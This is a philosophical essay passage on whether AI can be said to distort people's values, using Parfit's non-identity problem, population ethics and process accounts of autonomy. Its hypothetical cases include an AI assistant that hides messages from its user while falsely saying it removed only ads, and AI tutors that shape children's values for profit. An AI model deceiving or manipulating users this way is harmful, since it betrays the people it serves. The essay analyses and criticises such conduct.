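All these comparisons assume that Mina would not exist in the no-AI society. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, thinks that whether she would exist depends on what we mean by the same person. He first questions the common belief that our genes determine who we are. A patient whose cells all received new DNA by gene therapy, with no other change, would still own her house and owe the hospital for the treatment. Or suppose your parents had conceived a child who looked and behaved exactly as you do, and whom only a genetic test could tell apart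 from you. Wolf sees no reason to insist that this child would have been someone else, since we wouldn't say that of a child who differed from you only in having a slightly different nose.

Wolf concludes that the notion of identity is both vague and ambiguous, and that we should choose the version that suits our purpose. If a will leaves money to "Mitzi and John's fourth child", the executor needs only that description, whenever Mitzi and John conceive the child. Wolf thinks a similarly loose description is enough when we ask what we owe to future people. He gives the example of a man who rolls boulders down a mountain for fun. The man has a duty to anyone who might be on the path below, and a woman whose foot he crushes can complain simply because she was there. We likewise owe a decent climate to the people our choices will affect, whoever they turn out to be. Wolf therefore treats the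 different populations that might result from our choices as the same people for moral purposes.

Parfit had rejected a related idea, that a person's most important characteristics or descriptions settle who that person is. He was the second of his mother's three children. If being her second child were what made him Derek Parfit, then if she had not conceived him, he would have been his younger sister, who would then have been the second child. Wolf replies that his own view does not commit him to this. He accepts that on many reasonable notions of identity Parfit would never have existed. He claims only that on another notion, often the right one for moral questions, we can identify Parfit with whoever would have been the second child.

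This looser notion runs into trouble with Mina even before we ask about her values. Mitzi and John are a couple in every version of Wolf's example, but Mina's parents never meet without AI, so their first child doesn't exist in the no-AI society. We might match Mina with her mother's first child there, Ada, or with her father's first child, Leo, his son with another woman. Both fit Mina's description equally well, and they can't both be the person she would have been. Wolf also admits that choices that change how many people exist raise a further problem for his view, and developing AI was almost certainly such a choice. If Ken's sister had had no children, there would be nobody to match with Mina on her mother's side.

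If we could settle on Ada, Wolf's argument would help with questions of duty, such as whether a company that sold AI assistants to parents in the 2020s owed their future children some care. The company could not excuse itself by saying that different children would have been born without its products. But the argument would not show that AI distorted Mina's values, since a difference between Mina and Ada is not a change in either of them. Wolf tells us to choose a notion of identity that fits the purpose, and for explaining how someone came to hold her values, the useful notion is one that follows a single life from its beginning.

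In a footnote that Wolf quotes as a forerunner of his own view, Douglas MacLean suggested that we might say an act wrongs whoever fits a description, while still saying that it harms only a particular person who is worse off because of it. If a critic applies this distinction to values, "the company wronged Ken's niece" could be true even if "the company changed her values" is false.

### Worse for "her child"

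In 2007, Caspar Hare accepted that different acts would produce different children and asked how a parent should care about them. In his example, Mary conceives a child, Mariette, who has a health problem, when by waiting she could have conceived a healthy child. Mary has made things worse for "her child", because the child who fits those words is less healthy than the one who would have fitted them if she had waited. Philosophers call this worse *de dicto*, for whoever fits the description, but not *de re*, for the particular individual, Mariette. Hare argues that a good parent is concerned for her child in the *de dicto* sense. He argues that this gives Mariette a special complaint, because only she can say to Mary "I am your child", in the words that Wolf quotes, whereas anyone can say that Mary made the world worse.

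Parfit had allowed that claims about "her child" can be true, but he doubted that they explain what is wrong with the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point was that no familiar moral principle lets us conclude that a choice is wrong because it is worse for "her child" in this sense. David Wasserman raises the doubt from the child's point of view. If Mariette could only have existed with her health problem, her life may seem well worth having despite it, and it is hard to see what she could resent about how she was treated.

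Hare's suggestion is most convincing when someone's job is to care for whoever fills a place. A head teacher in 2027 should care about the pupils of 2040 without knowing who they will be. If she buys AI tutors that leave those pupils with worse values than another set of pupils would have had, she has failed in her job, even if the tutors also changed who moved to the area and therefore who was born there. As one of the pupils, Mina has a special reason to object. The critic can then truthfully say that the school made the values of "its pupils" worse.

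That still isn't a distortion of Mina's values, because Hare's claim compares her with another pupil. The claim also requires a standard for ranking the two pupils' values. In Hare's example, Mariette's poor health provides that standard.

### Mina's chances of existing

Melinda Roberts accepts that different sperm and egg cells produce different people, but questions what this implies about harm. *The Non-identity Fallacy* (Roberts 2007) examines what she calls the "can't-expect-better" problem. In many non-identity cases the agents could have done better by the same child, and the usual reply is only that this was extremely unlikely. No law of nature prevented Kavka's couple from refusing the slave contract and still conceiving at the same moment, in which case the same child would have been born free.

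Philosophers usually set this possibility aside as too improbable to matter. Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics*, replies that the child's existence was just as improbable under the contract. Just before the couple decided, nobody could have predicted which sperm cell would reach the egg, whatever they chose. She compares lotteries. If two tickets cost the same and have the same tiny chance of winning, a sensible person takes the one with the larger prize. She puts the point in terms of expected wellbeing, which for a person $p$ and an act $a$ is

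$$\sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a)\, W(p,o),$$

the sum, over every possible outcome $o$, of the chance of that outcome if the agent does $a$ multiplied by $p$'s wellbeing in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the child's life is worth 2 as a slave and 8 as a free person, counts as 0 if the child never exists, and that the chance of this particular child is one in a hundred million either way. The contract then gives the child an expected wellbeing of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and refusal gives $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so refusing is four times better for the child. People who think otherwise, Roberts argues, are comparing the 2 that the child actually got with the $8 \times 10^{-8}$ that the child could have expected. She calls this mistake the "nonidentity fallacy".

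Roberts asks whether the agents could have done better for a person, and not only what they would have done instead. Suppose I shoot Harry in the arm, and would otherwise have shot him in the heart. I have still done wrong if I could have left him alone. Roberts therefore thinks it is beside the point to object that the couple would not have had a child at all if they had refused the contract.

Roberts concedes that the chances are not always equal. A fertility treatment may add a risk to a child's health but also make that particular child more likely to exist, so the child's expected wellbeing may be higher with the treatment. In such cases she doubts that choosing the treatment is clearly wrong. Her argument also helps little with Parfit's 14-year-old girl, because a child conceived years later would have come from a different egg. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists published criticism by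 Greene, Smilansky and Harney.

The matching service that introduced Mina's parents may have worked like the fertility treatment. Suppose Mina's values make her own life go worse, so that it is worth 6 with AI and would be worth 8 without it. Her expected wellbeing is still higher with AI if AI raised her chance of existing by more than a third, because $8/6 = 4/3$. If her parents lived on the same street, they may have been about as likely to meet without the service, and Roberts's argument would then apply in full. If they lived in distant cities, the service probably raised their chance of meeting many times over.

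Even where the chances are equal, Roberts's argument proves less about values than about wellbeing. To show that an act may have been worse for someone, she needs only one available outcome in which that person is better off. But almost everybody, including Ken, could have held different values in some possible history, and it would be absurd to conclude that everything that helped prevent that history distorted their values. A critic can use her method only by asking the narrower question of what Mina usually values in the rare histories without AI in which she exists because her parents met by luck and conceived her at just the right moment.

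That question places Mina herself in a world without AI, so it may be the closest available comparison to the one the critic wanted. It can make sense of "Mina would have cared more about her neighbours", as long as the critic explains that this means "if she had somehow existed anyway". But answering it does not show what would in fact have happened without AI. An engineer who wanted Mina's assistant to follow the values she holds in those histories would have to explain why they should outweigh the values she actually has.

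## 1984 to 2017: judging the values of one population against those of another

Parfit compared populations regardless of who their members were. If the same approach works for values, a critic can say that AI made the values of Ken's country worse without saying what Mina would have valued.

### Principle Q

Under Parfit's principle Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one in which people would have a lower quality of life.

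Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) describes Clare, who knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. One child will exist either way, and the child conceived now would have the shorter life, so Q implies that it is worse if Clare doesn't wait, although this is worse for nobody.

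Q has the uncomfortable consequence that, if it was better for the 14-year-old girl to wait, it is still true years later that things would have gone better if she had waited and had a different child instead of her son. Parfit believes he could accept this even if he were the son, because it doesn't mean that the son's existence is bad or that his mother ought to wish he had never existed. The son can also see for himself that a good start in life is better than a bad one. If we extended Q to values, Mina would have to accept that it would have been better if somebody with other values had lived in her place, but she may not agree that those values are better.

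Parfit also asked whether it matters that a bad effect is worse for nobody. He imagines two medical programmes and money for only one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would give the child a disability, and treat it. In the second, they test women who plan to conceive for a different condition that would have the same effect. This condition can't be treated but always passes within two months, so doctors advise the women who have it to wait. Either programme would mean that 1,000 children a year are born without the disability instead of with it. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that doctors could have cured. If it cancels the second, just as many children will be disabled, but they would not have been born if the programme had gone ahead, because their parents would have had different children.

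Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, a position he calls the No-Difference View. He reasons that the children in the first group would be no worse off than those in the second, since they wouldn't know that a cure had been possible. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, quotes Tim Mulgan's formulation that discovering a choice changes who exists, when we had thought it didn't, should make no difference to our moral deliberations.

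Neither Parfit nor Mulgan is writing about values here, but the No-Difference View can be extended to values. Suppose an AI tutor makes 1,000 schoolchildren a year contemptuous of their neighbours, and a matching service each year leads to the birth of 1,000 children who will grow up contemptuous, in place of 1,000 others who would not have. On the extended view, the two products are equally bad. Only the tutor changes anyone's values, however, so a critic who relies on this view can call the matching service's effect bad but has no reason yet to call it a distortion.

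### When the numbers differ

Q applies only when the same number of people would exist in either outcome, and adopting AI almost certainly changed that number. In 1984 Parfit hoped to find a wider principle, which he called Theory X, but did not. The 2017 paper proposes a candidate. He submitted it as an unfinished draft on 1 January 2017 and died that night.

The proposal starts from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea that causing someone to have a life worth living is good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit can then say that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the two outcomes contain different people. He calls this the Wide Principle.

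He contrasts the Wide Principle with a narrow one, which counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for people who exist in both outcomes. Suppose that in one outcome Mary lives to 70 and Kate lives to 50, while in the other Kate lives to 60 and Ruth lives to 25. Only Kate exists in both, and she gains ten years in the second outcome, so the narrow principle favours it. This ignores the fact that Mary lives 45 years longer than Ruth. The first outcome contains 120 years of life and the second 85, and the Wide Principle favours the first. Someone who judged what AI did to a country's values by looking only at people who would exist with or without AI, such as Ken, could make the same mistake.

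Parfit's Wide Dual Principle compares populations of different sizes by both how much an outcome benefits people together and how much it benefits each of them. It is better for $N$ people to exist at a wellbeing level of 100 than for $2N$ other people to exist at 50, because the total is the same and each person gets more. It is also better for $2N$ people to exist at 100 than for $N$ people to. Between $N$ people at 100 and $2N$ people at 75, the first outcome benefits each person more and the second benefits people more together, and Parfit says only that this case is harder to decide.

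He is more confident about extreme cases. A hundred billion people at level 1 have a hundred times the total wellbeing of a million people at level 1,000, but he thinks it plausible that the smaller population is the better outcome, because each person in it gets a thousand times more. So the principle doesn't force him to prefer a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. He had rejected an earlier version because it implied that preference.

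A critic of AI could accept the part about each person without the part about totals, because it would be odd to say that AI had improved a country's values simply by increasing the number of reasonably decent people in it.

### The missing ranking

Under the principle for values, it would be worse if those who live hold worse values than those who would have lived. This doesn't depend on Mina existing in the no-AI society, so the non-identity problem doesn't affect it. But it needs a ranking of values, which would fill the role that quality of life had in Parfit's cases.

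In Jonsson's simplified version of Depletion, we can rank lives by their wellbeing numbers. One person lives in each period. Under Conservation everyone has a wellbeing of 2, and under Depletion the first two people have 3 and everyone after them has 1. Jonsson compares "the person born at time $t$" in one future with whoever is born at that time in the other. He is therefore comparing role descriptions, which he justifies by the No-Difference View. From the third period on, the person in that role has 1 under Depletion instead of 2. We could also compare "the person born in Ken's country on a certain day in 2027" across the two histories, but we would only learn from a survey that one of them puts success first and the other puts neighbours first, which gives us no numbers to rank them by.

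We could get the numbers by asking each population to rate both sets of values out of 10. Suppose each rates its own values highly and the other's moderately highly.

| | Values of the actual society | Values of the no-AI society |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the actual population | 8 | 5 |
| Rating by the no-AI population | 5 | 8 |

AI left the country with values that are three points better by the first row and three points worse by the second. Both columns average 6.5, but only because the invented numbers are symmetric, so the tie doesn't show that the two sets of values are equally good.

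Other ways of combining the ratings are no better. If 60 million people live in the actual society and 50 million in the no-AI society, averaging all 110 million ratings puts the actual society's values ahead, at about 6.6 to 6.4. Swapping the population sizes reverses the result, so whether AI improved people's values would depend on whether it raised the birth rate. Or, if the no-AI population judges more harshly and gives the actual society's values 2 instead of 5, the columns now add up to 10 and 13, and the no-AI values come out ahead because the people who hold them are less tolerant.

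The ratings might not follow this pattern. People usually think their values are better than the alternatives, but they sometimes wish they cared about other things. If most people in 2060 rated the no-AI society's values above their own, the critic would have a ranking that neither population disputed. The comparison is harder when people are content with their own values.

### Plastic trees

Environmental philosophers met a version of the difficult case before anyone had named the non-identity problem. In 1973 Martin Krieger published "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" in *Science*. Sagoff (1974), in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, quotes his remark that "the demand for rare environments is a learned one". Krieger thought that advertising had created this demand and could equally create a liking for plentiful substitutes, and that public policy could teach people to want environments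 that are cheap to provide.

Sagoff treats this as the absurd result of a popular argument for conservation. If we should preserve forests because people enjoy them, and people can learn to enjoy plastic, then we may as well cut down the trees in Sequoia National Park, plant soybeans there, and put up lifelike plastic redwoods nearer to Disneyland, where more tourists would see them. Sagoff objects that pleasure can't justify what we do, and that the activity must instead justify the pleasure. His objection doesn't depend on people secretly preferring real trees. He points out that crowds have long enjoyed public floggings, and their enjoyment doesn't count in favour of flogging.

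Others have doubted that people who grow up among plastic trees lose anything. *How Valid are Future Generations' Arguments for Preserving Wilderness?* (More, Averill and Stevens, 2000) describes the argument that people who never knew wild nature cannot develop an appreciation for it, so its absence cannot harm them, much as we are not harmed by knowing dinosaurs only from museums. The paper also reports a reply by the philosopher John O'Neill, who thinks we have a duty to ensure that future people appreciate our achievements, including our arts and sciences. If duties to neighbours are among those achievements, Ken's generation failed Mina's by letting them fade. This charge is against people who were alive at the time and could have taught their children differently, so it requires no comparison with people who never exist. But it assumes that the old way of ranking neighbours and success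 was an achievement.

The same question arises about how to treat future generations fairly. If all that matters is how well people's lives go by their own standards, one generation could use up the world's resources as long as it taught the next to want very little. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, calls such wants "cheap preferences". One objection she lists, taken from Bykvist (2009), *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice*, is that educators could teach children to adjust their desires to worthless circumstances. She replies that anyone who measures wellbeing only by people's own preferences would have to abandon that measure to meet this objection.

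Zwarthoed does think that such a person can meet two other objections, that shaping children's preferences threatens their autonomy and that it lets their parents take too much. She answers that parents can give children cheap preferences and still teach them to think for themselves. But those children may later change their minds and want more, so the parents must also save enough to allow for that. A similar condition for AI would be that Mina can reconsider the place of success in her life and would still find neighbours who welcomed her if she did. However, Zwarthoed counts only people's preferences about what happens to themselves, so her measure would leave out Mina's views about what she owes to others, and the critic's complaint is about those views.

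Shaping what later people value can be benign. Rini (2015) sets out the view that if we can make future generations more caring, we obviously should. Later generations will have to finish the work of ending racism, for example, so we may as well give them a head start. She adds that there are also reasons not to interfere with the future's course. On the first view, if AI had made Mina's generation kinder, that would have been worth celebrating. By the same reasoning, Sagoff's plastic forest looks bad only to someone who already thinks real trees are worth more.

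### Who could rank the two sets of values?

Ken and the other shared people exist in both histories, which seems to make them good judges, but Ken's answer may depend on which history he has lived through. At seventy in the actual society, he ranks success first and will probably give that society's values the 8, while at seventy in the no-AI society he may well give the 8 to the values he holds there. His two judgments would then conflict in the same way as those of the two populations.

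Zwarthoed borrows a method from the economist John Harsanyi that relies on most people's ability to imagine fairly accurately what it is like for someone else to have what *she* wants. Zwarthoed suggests that generations whose lives overlap could use this ability to agree on a common standard for how well off each of them is, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. No such chain links the two histories. Ken knows Mina in one and may know Ada in the other, but nobody knows both. The method would also measure only how satisfied Mina and Ada are, and contented people can have bad values.

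In 2015, before the two histories split, Ken was twenty-five and had the same opinions in both, so his ratings would not be the product of either. But he would be biased toward whichever society had changed less since then. Judges from 1815 would probably have marked down almost any later society for letting women vote. People who exist in both histories, as they were before AI, can tell us how far each society has moved from a starting point, but not whether it changed for the better.

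Letting one of the two populations decide is worse. If the actual population decides, any influence that succeeds completely will be judged acceptable, because the people it has persuaded will approve of the result. Krieger's advertisers could defend plastic trees in this way. If the no-AI population decides, AI can be judged to have made values worse whenever it leads people to care about something that the no-AI population thinks is silly. The man whose assistant led him to care about farm animals would then count as someone whose values AI had made worse.

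Perhaps we should ask what people would think after ideal reflection. Zwarthoed uses the philosopher Richard Arneson's account of this, which describes the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Suppose Mina and Ada both deliberated this way and both ended up putting neighbours first. The critic would then have a ranking that didn't depend on which of them existed. Mina's actual values would be further from the shared conclusion than Ada's, and AI would be the reason someone like Mina existed.

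But Mina and Ada may not agree. Mina would start her reflection from a life in which success came first, and Ada from one in which neighbours did, and two people can reason without error from different starting points to different conclusions. If they still disagree, the conflict in the table recurs, with reflective ratings in place of the original ones. It is also unclear what would count as error-free reasoning for Mina, who has relied on an assistant since childhood to tell her which considerations are relevant. Nobody can carry out the procedure in full, so a critic who appeals to it is predicting its result.

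That leaves a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, even after reflection. Such standards are easiest to defend for basic needs. *Environmental Ethics* points out that our descendants will need cropland, water and protection from radiation, whatever their tastes in music or sport. Basic needs also give a partial ranking of values. If a society's values lead it to poison its own rivers, they are worse in at least one respect than values that don't, and people on both sides of the dispute should be able to see that. If Mina's generation cared so little for neighbours that old people like Ken died alone because nobody called a doctor, the critic could appeal to the same kind of fact.

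Most disagreements about success and neighbours are not like that. In a rich country with good public services, people who put success first may be as healthy and safe as people who put neighbours first. A critic who calls the first group's values worse has to defend a moral claim, such as that people owe their neighbours more than safety. That claim may well be true. Clark (2020) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who allowed that future people might learn to enjoy "totally artificial landscapes", and counts him among the many who find the prospect deplorable. But anyone who rejects the moral claim will also reject the verdict on AI, and information about the no-AI society will not settle the dispute.

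### The authority of people who never exist

Suppose somebody did find a convincing way to rank the two sets of values, or a government decided to trust the no-AI population's ranking. A government might then order companies to adjust people's AI assistants until the country's values were closer to those of the no-AI society. Mina could object that the people of that society will never exist, so their values have no authority over her.

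Her objection is strong. We normally have to take people's values into account because somebody holds them, has to live with the results, and can protest if we ignore them. That is true of Mina but not of Ada. Parfit describes a similar argument based on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. If people can reasonably reject a principle only when it is worse for them, then those who never exist cannot reasonably reject any principle. We would not be wronging them, "since we can't owe anything to people who never exist".

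The no-AI society is also only one of countless societies that never came about. Others have no television, no printing, or AI that arrived thirty years later, and the people in each have their own opinions about neighbours. If people who never exist had authority over us, the people in all these societies would have it, and we could not obey them all. The deference looks unreasonable from the other side too, because if the no-AI society had been the actual one, nobody there would have thought that Ada ought to become more like Mina.

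Parfit resists part of this reasoning. He notes Scanlon's admission that what we owe to one another is not the whole of morality, and he insists that merely possible people can affect whether an act is wrong. He thinks Clare acts wrongly because of what she could have done for a child who will never exist. But that child matters in the argument because they would have lived for eighty years, and Clare doesn't need to know what they would have thought about anything. Ada could matter in the same way, because her life might have gone better than Mina's, but this would still give her opinions no authority over Mina.

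He also finds it fairly plausible that we ought to give some benefits to actual people rather than greater benefits to merely possible people. He adds that such choices would make things go worse, and that if every generation favoured the living, they might together "wreck the Earth". If we may favour actual people even when wellbeing is at stake, it is hard to see why actual people should defer to the opinions of merely possible ones.

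Mina's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the values of the no-AI society as instructions. But the comparison can still be useful, because a baseline can be evidence of an influence even if nobody is obliged to follow it. A doctor may compare a smoker's lungs with the average for people of the same age who have never smoked. The smoker is not one of those people, and they have no authority over her, but the difference is still evidence of what smoking does.

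Suppose researchers estimate that 70 per cent of adults in Ken's country rank success above duties to neighbours, and that 30 per cent would have done so in the no-AI society. If the estimate is right, AI made this ranking much more common, whether or not the same people would have existed without it. The doctor knows that weaker lungs are worse, but the researchers have no comparable way to know whether 70 per cent is worse than 30, so the estimate alone is no reason to move anyone back.

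The diagnosis can be useful to the people of 2060 by their own standards, even if it requires nothing of them. Someone who puts success first may still be angry to learn that her country came to share her view because a few companies found that ambitious customers spend more, just as a man who is fond of his plastic tree may dislike hearing how much an advertiser paid to make him fond of it. She could then ask whether she has any other reason for her view. She may find that she has plenty, or that she doesn't mind how it spread, and she would not be obliged to change because of the forty points.

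## Since 1986: calling a person's values distorted without a comparison

A woman can resent how she came to put success first without claiming that she would otherwise have put neighbours first, because her complaint is about what somebody did to her. Since the 1980s several philosophers have answered Parfit with complaints of this kind. They hold that one person can wrong another without leaving them worse off, and so can wrong someone who would not otherwise have existed. They wrote about health and bad starts in life, and this report extends their argument to values.

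In his 1986 reply to Parfit, James Woodward describes an airline that refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black (quoted in Magnusson 2019, *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*). The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved Smith's life, yet the airline plainly wronged him. Woodward explains this by saying that people have particular rights, which we can't add together into one interest in being as well off as possible.

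A child who could only have had a bad start seems to be in a stranger position than Smith, because nobody could have respected the child's right to a better start. Woodward compares the parents to someone who makes a promise knowing that they can't keep it. David Archard argues similarly in *Wrongful Life* that I violate a child's right if I knowingly and avoidably put her where she cannot enjoy it, and that I do this if I create her knowing that she will never be able to enjoy it.

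Parfit replied with the case of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious woman's arm to save her life. Nobody thinks he violated her rights, and Parfit explains this by saying that she would have consented, because the operation was so much better for her than dying. Woodward answered that the surgeon doesn't violate a right in the first place, but he didn't say what makes the surgeon different from the airline. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, objects that Woodward's account of which rights people have looks ad hoc.

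### Claims that people have on one another

Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, try to supply the missing explanation. They start from the claims people have on one another, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls second-personal. If you are standing on my foot, anyone might want to end my pain because it is bad, but I also have the authority to demand that you get off. On their view, you wrong me by violating such a claim, however things turn out for me overall. The surgeon violates no claim because he acts on his patient's behalf. If he were using unconscious patients to improve his skills for profit, he might well be wronging them, even those whose lives he saved.

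In one of Hurley and Weinberg's examples, a plastic surgeon anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her looks without asking her. She may think she is better off, but he has wronged her. In another, a man who knows he has a serious disease sleeps with a woman without telling her, and infects both her and the child they conceive. Even a few minutes' delay would have meant a different child, so this is a non-identity case. Hurley and Weinberg think he wronged mother and child in the same way, by putting his own gratification before the claims each had on him.

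The plastic surgeon is a good model for some things that AI companies could do to people's values. Suppose a company secretly adjusts Mina's assistant to make her kinder to her neighbours, and it works. Even if everyone agrees that her values have improved, she can object that the company had no business changing them in secret. She can make this objection without ranking values or taking a view about the no-AI society. But the objection shows only that the company wronged her, and we still need to know when a value that somebody wrongly gave her is also distorted.

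### Bad states and minimum standards

Other replies keep the word "harm" but drop the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. In Seana Shiffrin's best-known case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift. If it hits you on the head and injures you, it has harmed you, even though the gold leaves you better off overall.

Harman's central case is a permissive policy on radioactive waste. Like Parfit's risky energy policy, it would change who is born. It would save the present generation some inconvenience, but it would also cause deformities, burns and early deaths from cancer. Harman thinks an action harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if she would not have existed without it. Harman argues that the many benefits in the victims' lives don't justify this harm, because under the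 safer policy other people would live and enjoy roughly parallel benefits without those injuries. The benefits therefore support both policies about equally, and only the inconvenience saved is left to weigh against the harm.

This reasoning is harder to apply to values. Harman can list pain and burns as bad states because they are bad for whoever has them, and she suggests measuring such states against a normal, healthy human body. She extends the list to the trauma and emotional problems of a child whose mother is too young to cope. So if Mina's contempt for her neighbours has left her lonely and anxious, the loneliness and anxiety could count as harms. But if Mina is cheerful about it, a critic must say that holding such values is itself a bad state, and there is no agreed description of healthy values.

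One possible standard is a minimum. Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, argue that an action harms a person if it causes her to fall below a level of wellbeing to which she is entitled. They also keep the ordinary comparative test, and count an action as harmful if it is harmful on either test. They describe a woman who, like Parfit's Clare, could have a healthier child by waiting, but the child she would have now would have only a slight handicap and would live well above the minimum. On their view she does not owe it to that child to wait, though she may be obliged to wait for other people's sake.

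A minimum for values could require, as Zwarthoed's work suggests, that Mina be able to reconsider the place of success in her life, whatever she concludes. She would also be entitled to know that people live by other values and to have the skills to weigh them. Someone who helped to bring her up without these things would have wronged her, even if she would never have existed in better conditions. If she had them all but heard somewhat more about success than about neighbours, she would be above the minimum and have no complaint of this kind.

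Meyer and Roser also warn against setting the minimum by what other people have. If the minimum were the average among Mina's contemporaries, any level would be acceptable as long as everybody was equally badly off. One company could sell the same AI tutor to every school, and if that tutor kept all its pupils from hearing about other ways of life, none of them would be below average.

### How the values came about

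The remaining approach is to look at how a person acquired her values. Philosophers who write about autonomy, which is roughly the ability to live by values that are one's own, have proposed several accounts. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses preferences that adjust to what is available without the person noticing, as when the fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. John Christman suggested in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention, provided that nothing was blocking her ability to reflect. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a very hard-working philosopher and Beth is an easy-going one. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann. Only Ann then lives by values that are her own.

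None of them was writing about AI, but their ideas suggest a process account of Mina's case. On this account, her values are distorted if somebody or something produced them by deceiving her, by exploiting a weakness of hers, or in a way that kept her from reflecting, whatever she would otherwise have valued. This account rejects the premise, in the argument about values, that AI distorted Mina's values only if there are other values she would have had without it.

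The account still needs some claims about what would have happened. A tutor's lies produced Mina's contempt only if they contributed to it, and Christman's test depends on how she would react to the process if she attended to it. But both claims are about a girl who already exists, and neither depends on who would have been born without AI. The evidence is also easier to get, because a company may have kept its instructions to the tutor and records of what the tutor told her.

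A process account has to distinguish a wrong that produces a value from a wrong that merely comes before it. Harman describes a man who suffered terribly in a Nazi concentration camp, came out of it with a deeper understanding of life, and does not wish it had never happened. The Nazis wronged him, and he would not have his present values if they hadn't. Yet it would be odd to call those values distorted, since he reached them by thinking about what he had been through, whereas Beth's values came straight from the brainwashing.

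Sharma and colleagues tested whether a judgment fits the user's own values. This test works best for adults who had settled values before they used an assistant. If an assistant deceived Mina from the age of five, it may have produced her deepest values, and her later judgments may fit them perfectly. With a process account, we can also examine how she got those deepest values.

### Ken changes his mind twice

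The process account and the comparison with a no-AI society can disagree in either direction. Ken is the better example of this because the comparison has an answer in his case.

In 2035 Ken is forty-five and his AI assistant sorts his messages. Its maker has found that ambitious customers spend more. The assistant shows him his neighbours' complaints and requests, hides their thanks and invitations, and tells him that it has left out only advertisements. After three years he has concluded that his neighbours only want things from him, and his score on the survey of how highly people prioritise success has risen from 3 to 8. In the no-AI society, Ken takes over a struggling firm at about the same time, works every evening, loses touch with the people in his street, and also ends up at 8. There is no difference between the two Kens' scores, but on the process account the assistant has plainly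 deceived the first Ken.

During the same years Ken, who has always favoured long prison sentences, asks the assistant whether they reduce crime. It gives him accurate figures and the best arguments on each side, and tells him where the evidence is weak. He argues with friends, visits a prison, and after a year decides that most sentences are too long. In the no-AI society he never looks into the question and still favours long sentences at seventy. The comparison shows a large change due to AI, but on the process account nothing went wrong.

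The process account seems right both times about whether AI distorted Ken's values. The company could say that Ken would have ended up at 8 anyway, but the airline could say something similar to Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Bontly that a simple "but for" test fails even for ordinary harm, because a second cause may have been ready to produce the same result. The comparison could still matter for compensation, since a court might reasonably award Ken less if he would have lost his neighbours anyway.

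The process account has a harder time with influence that involves no lie. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, for example, the assistant pulls its user back toward an outdated estimate of her values. If the company knows about the pull and keeps quiet, she can complain that it hid something she would have wanted to resist. If nobody knows, the process account gives her less ground for complaint, although the comparison may show a large effect.

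David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* gives a further reason not to rely only on comparing Ken with himself. Velleman doubts that such comparisons show harm even when the same people exist in both histories. He imagines a nuclear war in 2150 that kills people who would also have been born if governments had banned the weapons in 2015, and he denies that keeping the weapons harmed them in the way that matters. His argument begins with Parfit's story of a man and his replica on Mars. They are almost exactly alike, but neither can inherit the other's experiences, so neither is the "I" in the other's thoughts. Ken and the Ken of the no-AI society can't inherit each other's experiences either. Most people will find Velleman's conclusion about the war hard to accept, but even if he is right, a complaint about deception still holds, because it concerns only the actual Ken.

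### Parents do it too

Nobody consents to their upbringing. Parents praise children, scold them and tell them frightening stories before they are old enough to weigh reasons, and most of what a six-year-old thinks about sharing comes from this. If forming someone's values without her consent distorts those values, everyone's values are distorted.

Consent therefore can't be the test. Hurley and Weinberg quote the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who observes that we worry about missing consent only when an action would be wrong without it. He says an exploitative relationship is wrong because it is exploitative. A process account likewise needs an independent norm for deciding which influences are improper.

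The surgeon suggests asking for whose sake someone exerts the influence. Parents who teach their daughter to share are usually acting for her, at least in part, whereas a company whose tutor turns pupils into loyal customers is acting for itself. But a good motive is not enough, because a sincere zealot may hide every other point of view from a child to save her soul. The norm should also require that the child can examine the lesson when she is older. A father who tells the story of the boy who cried wolf uses fear and an invented tale, but his son can later ask whether lying is always wrong and get an honest answer.

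Harman's discussion of deaf children helps explain why parents get more latitude than companies. Tammy, like Clare, could have had a healthy child by waiting two months, whereas any child of Patty's would be deaf. Harman thinks both harm their children by conceiving, but that only Tammy clearly acts wrongly. Patty could avoid the harm only by never conceiving, so her reason for conceiving is much stronger. Similarly, all parents pass on some of their prejudices, and they cannot raise a child without influencing her. A company that could have sold an honest tutor at the same price is more like Tammy.

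Critics of the birthright argument, including David Boonin, object that its supporters invent a right to get the verdict they want, and someone could say the same about a right not to be manipulated. Magnusson replies that the rights of future children are the rights that living children already have. This reply works at least as well here. If it is wrong to deceive a living eight-year-old for profit, it will be wrong to deceive Mina for profit when she is eight, and anyone who plans this in advance is planning a wrong.

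The norm applies equally to people and machines, so a manipulative grandmother can distort a child's values and an honest chatbot need not. It is also a moral claim, and a community that prizes obedience may reject the part about examining lessons later, which brings back some of the difficulty of ranking the values themselves. But people who disagree about whether success matters more than neighbours can mostly agree that a stranger shouldn't lie to their children for money, and the process account only requires a critic to show that the tutor did this.

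### Glad to be alive, and content with her values

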